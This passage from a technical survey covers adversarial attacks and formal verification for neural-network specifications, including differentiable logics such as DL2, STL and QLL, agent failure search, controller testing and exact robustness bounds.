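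F depends on the input both directly and through the network, so PGD can raise F by lowering the energy of the starting state as well as by raising the predicted energy. Qin and colleagues searched a small L∞ ball around each test state. The ball lets w and h vary independently, so it includes positions that are not exactly one pendulum length from the pivot. A violation at such a position is a real violation of F, but it involves a state the pendulum cannot reach.

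#### Bounds from both sides

Qin and colleagues also built a verifier for specifications like this one. Most earlier verifiers required F to be a linear function of the output, so they could not handle energy, which contains squares. Their verifier replaces the network and F with a simpler set that contains every possible result, then finds the highest F in that set. If this value is below zero, the specification holds. If it is above zero, the network may still satisfy the specification, because the simpler set also contains results the network never produces.

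As with robust accuracy, the verifier gives a lower bound on the share of test states that meet the specification, and PGD gives an upper bound.

The pendulum's state has only three numbers, so the researchers could compare the verifier with a search over a grid of more than 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of the test states, and the verifier proved 70.00% safe. The verifier ran about ten times faster. The grid search tests only the grid points, so 73.98% is another upper bound on the share of safe states unless one also limits how much F can change between points.

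At a radius of 0.06, the reported gap between grid search and proof grew to 22.05 percentage points. The share of safe states cannot rise with the radius, so a gap that wide implies that the verifier proved at most 51.93% of states safe. This is hard to reconcile with the 64.16% that the same paper reports for apparently the same network at the same radius.

Qin and colleagues had trained this network with a penalty for breaking energy conservation. They used the verifier to compare it with a network trained only for accurate predictions. The two were similarly accurate on test data, but the verifier proved only 34.53% of states safe for the network trained without the penalty. When the researchers fed each network's predictions back into it for 200 steps, the motion predicted by the network trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the true motion and came to rest, while the motion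 predicted by the other kept swinging. This supports testing the specification as well as average accuracy, though the comparison covers only one pair of networks.

#### Specifications about the meaning of labels

Some mistakes matter more than others. A self-driving car can afford to confuse a dog with a cat, but not a tree with another car. Qin and colleagues therefore gave each pair of classes a distance d and required that

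sum over classes j of d(true class, j) · P(j | x) ≤ 0.23

Suppose an image shows a truck, and the distance from "truck" is 0.1 for "car" and 1 for "bird". A classifier that gives "truck" a probability of 0.70, "car" 0.20 and "bird" 0.10 has an expected distance of 0.12, which the specification allows. If a perturbation moves 0.15 of the probability from "truck" to "bird", the expected distance rises to 0.27. This violates the specification even though the classifier still labels the image "truck".

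On CIFAR-10, the verifier and PGD agreed closely. For perturbations up to 6/255, fewer than 0.9% of the images were left undecided.

A third specification limited the expected error when a program adds two handwritten digits, as accounting software might. Errors can cancel, since reading 3 and 7 as 4 and 6 still gives a sum of 10. Less than 1.5% of cases were undecided at a radius of 2/255, but about 13% were undecided at 6/255. The researchers suspected that their approximation became too loose when it involved multiplying probabilities.

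### Testing agents without gradients

DeepMind's researchers also tested agents, which are systems that learn to act through trial and error. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for starting conditions that make a trained agent fail. One agent drove a simulated racing car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over.

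Each run shows only whether the agent failed, so there is no violation function to maximize. Failures were also rare, with the median humanoid agent failing once in 110,000 runs. Training took about 300,000 runs, and the same number of random test runs would still have a more than 5% chance of finding no failures.

Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed much more often and whose failures had already been recorded during training. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran it only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until it failed.

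They did not simply maximise the predictor's output, because the agent may not fail often where that output is highest. They also kept to conditions from the agent's normal environment, so every failure they found could occur in ordinary use.

| Agent | Runs to find a failure, random testing | Runs with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

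These are medians over five agents of each kind. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The researchers also tried rerunning the conditions that had caused failures during training. This took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure on the humanoid, and it found none for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it still had other weaknesses.

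#### Estimating how often an agent fails

The same predictor can help estimate the overall failure rate, which a PGD attack does not provide. Importance sampling tests difficult conditions more often than they occur, then gives those results less weight to compensate.

Suppose 1% of racetracks are difficult, and the agent crashes on 10% of its runs on those tracks but never on others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random runs would produce about one crash. If half of the 1,000 runs use difficult tracks instead, the agent will crash about 50 times. Difficult tracks are now 50 times too common, so each crash counts as one fiftieth of a crash. This gives the correct rate of about one in 1,000, estimated from about 50 crashes instead of one.

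Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If the finished agent has a weakness that its earlier versions did not show, the predictor may rate the relevant conditions as safe. The search will then rarely test those conditions, and with a limited number of runs it will often underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using the result from those tests if they find several failures.

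Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched over the environment itself. According to Kohli and colleagues, this work tested agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes about as well as people on average. A gradient-free search for mazes that minimised the agent's expected reward found some where the agents almost always failed to reach the goal. The agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls, which left mazes that looked very easy. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes.

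## Logical and temporal requirements as loss functions, 2018 to 2026

A limit on a predicted energy is a single inequality, so its violation function is easy to write. Other requirements join several conditions with "and" and "or", or apply over a period of time. A vehicle, for example, may have to keep its distance at every moment and slow down before the end of the journey. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns each comparison in such a requirement into a number, and each "and" or "or" into an operation on numbers. A program can then backpropagate from the final number to the input, as it does from any other loss.

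### The rules of DL2

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate a formula into a loss that is zero if the formula holds and positive if it does not:

loss(a ≤ b) = max(a − b, 0)

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B)

loss(A or B) = loss(A) · loss(B)

Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle or drive at no more than 1 metre per second. If it is 1.5 metres away and moving at 1.4 metres per second, the two losses are 0.5 and 0.4. The loss for "or" is their product, 0.2, which falls to zero if the vehicle slows to 1 metre per second. The loss for "and" would be their sum, 0.9, and the vehicle would have to correct both its distance and its speed to bring it to zero.

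DL2 moves "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons, so "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)". DL2 has no translation for the words "for every input". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) points out that DL2 handles them outside the language, by searching over the inputs.

That search looks for a violation by minimising the loss of the negated formula. Maximising the loss of the original formula can fail because its gradient may be zero. For example, if the vehicle is 3 metres away, "distance at least 2" has a loss of zero, and small changes leave it at zero. The negation, "distance below 2", has a loss of 1, which falls as the vehicle gets closer.

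Fischer and colleagues found that the loss is harder to minimise when it also includes limits on the input. A distance between images and a difference between logits have different scales, and the optimiser tends to reduce one but not the other. During training, Fischer and colleagues therefore enforce these limits by projection, which makes the search an ordinary PGD attack.

Translating a requirement into a differentiable form can change it. According to *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021), DL2's robustness formula requires the correct class to have a probability above 0.52. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and two other classes 0.30 and 0.25 is right but violates this formula. Casadio and colleagues say DL2 uses a threshold because picking the most probable class is not differentiable. But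 DL2's query language avoids that problem by comparing the chosen class with each of the others.

### Querying a network

Fischer and colleagues also used DL2 to search for inputs with any properties a user describes. In one query, they searched for an image that a classifier labels "truck" and that differs from a given photograph of a deer by more than 5 but less than 25 brightness levels. In others, they searched for an image that switches off a particular neuron, or one that two networks label differently.

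For queries, DL2 uses L-BFGS with limits on each variable, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The gradient of an L∞ distance is zero for every pixel except the one that has changed most, so DL2 replaces an L∞ limit with a separate inequality for each pixel. Every pixel that breaks the limit can then have a nonzero gradient.

The researchers wrote 18 query templates and filled in each one ten times for each of five image collections. One template only ran a network, and two were not available for ImageNet. Of the 830 remaining searches, 785 found a solution within two minutes.

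Most of the failures came from three query templates that limit the L∞ distance from a given image. On ImageNet, only 2 of these 30 queries succeeded, compared with 119 of the 120 others. Fischer and colleagues say they do not know whether the unsolved queries have solutions. Many probably do, because Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks succeeded on ImageNet. A sign-based attack with projection seems better suited to these queries than a general query solver.

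Adding conditions can also make a query harder to solve. In one test, DL2 searched for an adversarial perturbation of a digit whose values increase along every row, which adds 756 inequalities. It found one for all nine target classes, in 101 seconds on average. Requiring the values to increase down every column as well raised the total to 1,512 inequalities, and DL2 then solved the query for only one target class within five minutes.

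### Minima and maxima over time

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and engineers use it to test control systems. Its score is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. Researchers call this score robustness. The requirement that an output change by at most δ, for example, scores δ minus the change, as *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) explains. In the standard version, minima and maxima do the rest:

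- "A and B" has the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" the higher.
- "Always A" has the lowest score that A reaches at any time.
- "Eventually A" has the highest score that A reaches at any time.

Suppose that over three time steps a vehicle keeps distances of 5, 3 and 2.5 metres and drives at 4, 2 and 0.5 metres per second. The rule is "always distance above 2, and eventually speed below 1".

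| Step | Distance | Distance − 2 | Speed | 1 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The "always" part scores 0.5, the lowest value in the third column, and the "eventually" part scores 0.5, the highest value in the last. The whole rule therefore holds with a margin of 0.5, which means that changing all six measurements by less than 0.5 each cannot break it.

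An attacker tries to push the score below zero. Only the third distance has a non-zero gradient in the "always" part, and only the third speed has one in the "eventually" part. The two parts are tied, so the software either picks one or divides the gradient between them. The first two steps get no gradient, although the distance at step 2 is only a metre above the limit.

The units also affect the result. If speed were measured in kilometres per hour, the third speed would be 1.8 below its limit of 3.6, so the "eventually" part would score 1.8. This would break the tie, and the whole gradient would go to the third distance.

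A minimum in the score can stop the search. Suppose the attack controls a sensor error u between −0.3 and 0.3, which changes only the second distance, making it 3 − 4u. At u = 0.3 the second distance is 1.8 metres, which breaks the rule. But at u = 0 the score depends only on step 3, so its gradient with respect to u is zero and PGD doesn't move. The second distance determines the score only when u is above 0.125, as it is in 29% of random starts.

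DL2 does better here. The negated rule is "distance at most 2 at some step, or speed at least 1 at every step", which gives

loss = (3 × 1 × 0.5) × (0 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.75

All three distances now have a gradient. Raising u lowers the loss at a rate of 3, so the search moves towards the violation. However, the product becomes unusable for long journeys. If the vehicle stays half a metre above the limit for 200 steps, the product of the distance terms is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. This rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point, so the program would report a violation that does not exist.

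### What smoothing costs

One can keep the structure of STL and replace each minimum with a smooth function:

soft minimum = −(1/p) · log( e^(−p·a₁) + e^(−p·a₂) + … + e^(−p·aₙ) )

Reversing all the signs gives a soft maximum. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, build a differentiable logic called QLL on these two functions, with lower numbers counting as truer. The constant p, which they call the hardness, controls how closely the functions follow the true minimum and maximum. For the vehicle, it has these effects:

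| p | Score of the whole rule | Share of the "always" gradient at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 0.35 | below 0.1% | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.43 | below 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Exact minimum | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At p = 1 the gradient reaches every step, but the score is negative even though the rule holds. At p = 10 the score is closer to the exact 0.50, and step 2 has almost no influence on it. A sign step still moves u, because it ignores the size of the gradient. In a real system, one input usually affects many time steps, so the influence of step 3 could outweigh that of step 2.

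The soft minimum of n scores can fall below the true minimum by up to (log n)/p. For two scores this bound is (log 2)/p, the constant Flinkow and colleagues give. With 1,000 time steps and p = 10, the error can reach 0.69, more than the vehicle's margin. The soft maximum errs in the other direction, so a formula that contains both can score too high or too low. Anyone who finds an apparent violation with a smoothed score therefore has to recalculate the score with the exact minimum and maximum.

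### Comparing the logics

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation for "and" on real-valued scores can have all three of these properties:

1. "A and A" has the same score as A.
2. The grouping makes no difference, so "(A and B) and C" has the same score as "A and (B and C)".
3. The operation is differentiable, and improving either part always improves the whole.

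The third property, shadow-lifting, is meant to reward gradual improvement before the whole formula holds, according to *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022). The minimum has only the first two properties. DL2's sum gives up the first, since repeating a violated condition doubles its loss. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a smooth version of STL that gives up the second. QLL violates the first, but only by the constant (log 2)/p.

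Fuzzy logics, an older family, give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1, but their gradients often vanish. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a system that scores "x₀ and x₁ both equal 1" as max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). At (0.2, 0.2) this score is zero and stays zero after any small change, so an optimiser has no direction to follow. DL2's loss for the same condition is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which falls as either number rises towards 1.

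| Logic | Is the score exact? | Where the gradient vanishes | With many conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | Zero exactly when the formula holds | Wherever the formula holds | A long "or" is a product, which can round to zero or overflow |
| STL with minima and maxima | The sign is correct, though a score of zero is ambiguous | On every condition except the deciding one | A single condition still decides the score |
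| Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic | "Or" can reach 1 when neither part does | For "and", wherever two truth values add up to less than 1 | With 100 conditions joined by "and", their average must exceed 0.99 |
| QLL | Only in the limit of large p | Nowhere, apart from rounding | The error grows with the logarithm of their number |

Flinkow and colleagues tested how these differences affect attacks and training. They trained small digit classifiers with each logic to keep the correct label within an L∞ radius of 0.2. They then ran Auto-PGD on the test images and a verifier on a sample of them, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The figures are averages over five training runs.

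| Logic used | No violation found by Auto-PGD | Proved safe | Undecided | Violation found by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| Fuzzy logic with minima (Gödel) | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Smooth STL | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |

With the Gödel logic, about 95 of 100 images would have seemed safe based on the attack, but the verifier found violations for almost all of them. The attack appears to use the score of the logic being tested. A fuzzy comparison has no gradient once it holds, so an attack that starts from a correctly labelled image has no direction to follow. When Flinkow and colleagues instead attacked ordinarily trained networks with the QLL score, the attack succeeded on every image.

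Flinkow and colleagues also tested a formula with only one comparison, to separate the effect of the score's range from that of "and" and "or". QLL and smooth STL treat such a formula identically, and the verifier proved 93.4% of the images safe with either one, compared with 24.2% with DL2. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that DL2's zero gradients partly explain this gap. But their training objective maximises the loss of the formula itself, while Fischer and colleagues minimised the loss of its negation, and that loss keeps a gradient. The comparison may therefore understate what DL2 can do when used as its designers intended.

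The size of QLL's lead is also uncertain. Its 46.0% result has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five runs, and Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative. They have no theorem linking a low QLL loss to a verified formula.

### Gradient search on controllers

A controller acts on a system, and the system's new state becomes the controller's next input. Testing the controller in this loop can reveal failures that build up over many steps. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) used gradients to search for input signals that make such a system violate an STL formula.

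They accepted that a minimum depends on one moment and built their method around it:

1. Simulate the system and find the critical time t*, the moment that decides the score. Also find the point z to which the state would have to move at t* to reach the edge of a violation.
2. Approximate the system along the run with linear equations, dx/dt = A(t)x + B(t)w, where x is the state and w is the input signal.
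3. Set λ to x(t*) − z and calculate it backwards in time with dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ. This gives the effect of earlier states on the distance from z.
4. Change the input at each time t by a small multiple of −B(t)ᵀλ(t), clip it to the allowed range, and simulate again.

The third step serves the same purpose as backpropagation but works through time steps instead of layers. It needs only the linear approximations, which common engineering software can provide, so the tester does not need to know the network's architecture. The method requires smooth activation functions, so it must be extended to handle ReLUs.

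The main test was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, a network with memory. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Starting from three constant flows, the gradient search reduced the score from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, but it never found a violation. It may have stopped so close because the loss targets the edge of the violating region, where the score is zero, and does not reward going further.

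Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined the gradient search with random sampling and with simulated annealing, neither of which uses gradients. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result so that it can leave a local minimum. The gradient search took over after 50 samples without improvement from random sampling, or 30 from simulated annealing.

| Method | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations | Average time |
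|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 seconds |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 seconds |
| Random sampling and gradients | 50 of 50 | 87 | 15.8 seconds |
| Simulated annealing and gradients | 50 of 50 | 62 | 13.1 seconds |

Neither random sampling nor gradient search found a violation alone. When they were combined, random sampling supplied different starting points, much as restarts do for PGD, and gradient steps led from there to violations. The test covered only one controller with a very narrow input range, so the ratio of 50 to 0 is unlikely to hold in general.

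In 2018, Yaghoubi and Fainekos knew of smoothed STL scores but considered the software too immature to use. The software has since improved. In 2020, Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone introduced STLCG, which turns an STL formula into a graph of simple operations that ordinary machine learning software can differentiate. Its successor, STLCG++ (2025), evaluates all time steps in parallel instead of one after another. GradSTL (2025) generates its code from a formal description of the smoothed scores, with machine-checked proofs that the scores are sound and the derivatives correct.

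#### When the simulator has no useful gradient

These tools differentiate the formula, but an attack also needs the derivative of everything between the input and the measured distances and speeds. A driving simulator may be a closed program that returns only the result. Collisions and traffic light changes can alter the outcome abruptly, and some choices, such as whether an object is a bin or a tree, cannot change by a small amount.

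Even if every step is differentiable, gradients can explode over a long simulation, as they can in PixelDefend's optimisation loop. If each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.1, 500 steps multiply it by about 5 × 10²⁰, so the gradient accurately predicts the effects only of changes far too small to matter.

Query-based search avoids these problems because it needs only the score. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test Baidu's self-driving system, Apollo, in a simulator. The program moves roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees, runs the simulation, and looks for arrangements that lower the STL score of a traffic law. The arrangements must follow published guidelines, such as keeping fixed objects more than 0.6 metres from a road with two or more lanes.

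The search made Apollo violate 15 of 24 traffic laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to drive on, but one arrangement of bins led it to mistake a red light for green. Sun and colleagues assumed no access to the gradients of Apollo's vision networks, so their method works for any driving system that a tester can run.

### Pairs of inputs

The loan rule compares two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. An attack that tries to maximise the difference between their scores can fail. Suppose a bank accepts applicants whose logit is positive, and the logit is 2 × income − debt, plus 0.2 for men. The logits of a man and an otherwise identical woman always differ by 0.2, so the gradient of that difference with respect to income and debt is zero.

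The bank's decisions for a man and a woman with the same finances differ only near the threshold. The bank accepts an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 whether the applicant is a man (logit 1.2) or a woman (logit 1.0). If the debt rises to 2.1, the logits are 0.1 and −0.1, and the bank accepts only the man. A search should therefore move both applicants towards the threshold until one crosses it.

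In 2020, Peixin Zhang and colleagues published a gradient search of this kind, called ADF, with two phases:

1. The global phase groups the data into clusters and starts from applicants in each one, so that the search covers different kinds of people. It compares an applicant with the version whose protected attribute differs, and changes the other attributes in directions that the gradients of both versions agree on, until the two decisions differ.
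2. The local phase starts from the pairs found in this way. It changes attributes that have little effect on the output, so the two decisions are likely to stay different and each change can produce another discriminatory pair.

Zhang and colleagues reported finding about 25 times as many discriminatory cases as earlier methods, in one seventh to one half of the time. The count is useful for comparing search methods, and the cases can be used to retrain a model, but the count does not measure how often the model discriminates. This is because the local phase deliberately produces many similar cases, and some of them may describe combinations of age, income and occupation that no real applicant has.

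### Where the specifications come from

Experts usually write the formulas by hand. This is difficult for a program that chooses the quality of streamed video, because often no choice is obviously correct for a given state of the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents SpecTRA, a method that derives specifications from older algorithms that engineers already trust.

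They tested it on Pensieve, a neural network that chooses one of six bit rates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for the next few seconds of video. A high rate looks better but can empty the buffer of downloaded video, which stops playback. They used two algorithms as references, one that relies mainly on the buffer level and one that plans ahead with a model.

SpecTRA records the choices of both references in many situations and divides the space of inputs into small boxes. It keeps the boxes in which the references left at least one bit rate unused, and joins neighbouring boxes into larger ones. Each larger box becomes the set S of a specification, and the bit rates that either reference chose there become the allowed outputs. For example, one specification allows only the two lowest bit rates when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds and three downloads have been slow.

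The method produced 30 specifications for Pensieve. Chaudhary and colleagues ran a verifier on three sizes of the network, with ten minutes for each specification:

| Network | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium (the original design) | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 |

They then used PGD to look for inputs on which the large network makes an extreme choice that a specification forbids. In one case, the network chose the lowest rate even though the buffer was well filled and only the latest download had been slow. The buffer-based reference would have chosen 1,850. In another, the buffer held a single piece of video after a slow download, and the network chose the highest rate, which could interrupt playback, where the reference would have chosen 300.

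These two choices are convincing because they look wrong even without the specifications. The number of violated specifications is harder to interpret. On the test recordings, the three networks satisfied the specifications in 97% to 99% of the situations that the specifications cover, while the planning reference did so in only 87%. A network can violate most of the specifications somewhere in their boxes and still follow them more often in ordinary use than one of the algorithms the specifications came from. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, partly because a network that copied the references in every situation could not outperform them.

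## Gradient attacks and formal verification, 2017 to 2026

Chaudhary and colleagues used a verifier to count the specifications that Pensieve violated, and PGD to see what the failures looked like. Many current verification tools combine an attack and a proof in one program. This works well if the attack finds most of the existing violations, which researchers can check on networks small enough to verify exactly. Gradient masking cannot distort exact verification, because a proof covers every allowed input whether or not the gradients are useful.

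### How close attacks come to the exact answer

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) calculated the distance to the nearest adversarial example and compared it with the distance the Carlini–Wagner attack had found. They used Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. Given a distance, Reluplex either proves that no input within it receives a chosen wrong label or returns an input that does. For example, if the attack had found an adversarial example at 0.042, they first tested 0.021. If Reluplex proved that distance safe, they next tested the midpoint of 0.021 and 0.042. If it found an adversarial example, they tested a smaller distance. They stopped when the remaining range was narrower than 0.001.

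Reluplex could handle only a few hundred neurons, so the experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits with 24 neurons in each hidden layer, and a second version trained with PGD. For each network, ten images were attacked towards each of the nine wrong labels.

| Network and distance | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
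| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The distances are averages over the searches that finished. Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks are nearly optimal, and that this supports the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues about first-order attacks. But in many individual cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found it. Random first steps made little difference, so restarts probably would not have helped much.

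They also used the exact distances to test PGD training. Reluplex finished 35 combinations of image and target label on both networks. For these, PGD training raised the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This improvement holds against every possible attack, though only for these images and this small network. In 7 of the 35 cases, PGD training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

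A small error in the distance matters most when the true distance is just below the radius of a test. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.193 and the attack gets no closer than 0.211, a test at ε = 0.2 wrongly counts the image as robust. In the experiments in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example if the nearest one lay close to the edge of the perturbation set.

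#### Exact robust accuracy

Like Wang and colleagues' verifier for output length, the verifier in these experiments uses mixed-integer programming, with a variable a that is 0 or 1 to record the state of a ReLU. Suppose that a ReLU's input s lies between −3 and 1. Its output y must then satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ a, y ≤ s + 3(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal s. A solver can then look for an allowed input on which a wrong class outscores the correct one, or prove that there is none.

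Most ReLUs do not need such a variable, because they cannot switch between zero and active within a small perturbation set. In one digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 could switch at ε = 0.1, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. In a PGD-trained network of the same design, 546 could switch, and the verifier took 136 seconds.

The verifier settled every test image on four versions of this classifier, each of which had gone through training for provable robustness at a different radius:

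| Radius ε | Error on clean images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of breakable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column counts only images that the network labels correctly when unperturbed but mislabels under some perturbation. At ε = 0.1, the error rate PGD found is within 0.3 percentage points of the exact rate, but PGD still missed about one in nine of these images. At ε = 0.4, it missed more than two in five. The networks differ in their training, so the larger radius may not explain the whole increase. A later attack would probably find some of the missing examples.

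The exact method can be too slow even for small networks. On another digit network, with 500 ReLUs, PGD found an error of 11.51%. The verifier raised this lower bound to 14.36% but could prove only that the error was at most 30.81%, because it ran out of time on many images.

### Branch and bound as an attack

Branch and bound searches through the possible states of the ReLUs instead of following the gradient. It picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU is at zero and one where it is active. It then calculates a lower bound on the margin in each case. If the bound is above zero, the case contains no violation and the program drops it. Otherwise, the program splits the case again.

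The two-input example, with the margin

m = c − d₁ − 0.5d₂ + 3 · max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1)

shows how this finds violations that PGD misses. With c = 0.9, sign steps of 0.25 from (0, 0) stay on the diagonal and never reach the violation at (1, 0). Branch and bound splits the only ReLU. In the case where it is at zero, d₁ + d₂ is at most 1 and the margin is 0.9 − d₁ − 0.5d₂. Both the margin and the limits are now linear, so a standard solver finds the exact minimum, −0.1 at (1, 0). This point is a violation, and the search can stop.

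In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used branch and bound as an attack to find adversarial examples that PGD misses. This is easier than verification because an attack needs only one violation and can search only the most promising cases, while a verifier has to rule out every case. Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a proof is practical only if the bounds eliminate nearly all of them early.

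### Turning other rules into misclassifications

Most attack programs look only for misclassifications. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) shows how to use these programs to test other rules by adding layers to the network so that breaking a rule becomes a misclassification.

Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a drone. It receives a greyscale camera image of 200 by 200 pixels and predicts a steering angle s, in degrees, and the probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The rule is

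for every image, if P ≤ 0.1, then −5 ≤ s ≤ 5

The reduction has six steps:

1. Negate the rule. An image breaks it if P ≤ 0.1 and either s < −5 or s > 5.
2. Split the result at each "or". This gives one case with P ≤ 0.1 and s < −5, and another with P ≤ 0.1 and s > 5. Each case gets its own copy of the network.
3. Add a layer at the front that takes numbers between 0 and 1 and stretches them to the allowed input range. For a distance sensor limited to between 2 and 10 metres, it would multiply by 8 and add 2. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so here the layer changes nothing.
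4. Carry the original input past the network to the end, so that conditions can refer to it as well as to the output.
5. Add a layer with one ReLU for each condition. The ReLU outputs zero if the condition holds, and otherwise the amount by which it fails.
6. Add two final outputs. The score for class 0 is the sum of the ReLUs, and the score for class 1 is always zero.

If any condition fails, the sum is positive and the new network predicts class 0. The sum is zero only when all the conditions hold, which means the input breaks the original rule. The method counts this tie as a misclassification. An ordinary attack can therefore start from any image and try to move it out of class 0.

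The fifth step cannot express a strict limit such as s < −5, so the program replaces −5 with the next lower number that the computer can represent. Ignoring this tiny difference, the score for class 0 in the first case is

max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, s + 5)

DL2 gives these two conditions the same loss. However, it would multiply the losses of the two cases, while Shriver and colleagues avoid long products by searching each case separately.

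#### Units and scale

Suppose DroNet predicts P = 0.3 and s = −2 for some image. The score is then 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, and steering accounts for 94% of it. The attack can lower the score quickly by changing the angle but only slightly by changing the probability, even if the probability is harder to bring below its limit. If DroNet gave the angle in radians, the steering term would be 0.052 instead of 3 and would make up only 21% of the score. The same images break the rule in either unit, but the attack follows a different path.

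Large scores can also stop the search. If the angle is 20 degrees from its limit, softmax gives class 1 a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cross-entropy gradient may then round to zero, as it does on defensively distilled networks, and the same remedies apply.

#### Which rules the reduction covers

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original rule holds exactly when every new network always chooses class 0. Verifiers can therefore use the reduction too. Once two networks are joined into one, the reduction also works for rules about both, such as a rule that a compressed network gives the same output as the original.

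The conditions must be linear inequalities connected by "and" and "or". This excludes the pendulum's energy, which contains squared terms. The researchers found that the reduction could express all the rules in 16 of 17 sets of test problems, which came from the verification literature and their own work. The only rule it could not express was about how a cruise control system behaves over time.

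### Attacks against the verifiers of 2021

Shriver and colleagues compared five gradient attacks, including FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD, with verifiers published between 2017 and 2020. The comparison also included TensorFuzz, which changes inputs at random. Each run had eight processor cores and a limit of one hour. PGD restarted from new random points until it succeeded or the hour ran out.

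| Networks | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by attacks and TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks that steer a car | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Two classifiers of handwritten digits | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0, could not run | 10 |

On the car networks, no single attack found all 82 violations. The basic iterative method found 74, PGD 73 and FGSM 69. TensorFuzz found none, probably because random changes explore very few of the possible inputs when each input has 30,000 numbers. TensorFuzz did better than the gradient attacks on ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs. The verifiers also did their best on ACAS Xu, though the attacks found three violations that the verifiers had missed.

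The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds across all the tests. This includes the time to add the layers but excludes failed searches, some of which ran for the full hour.

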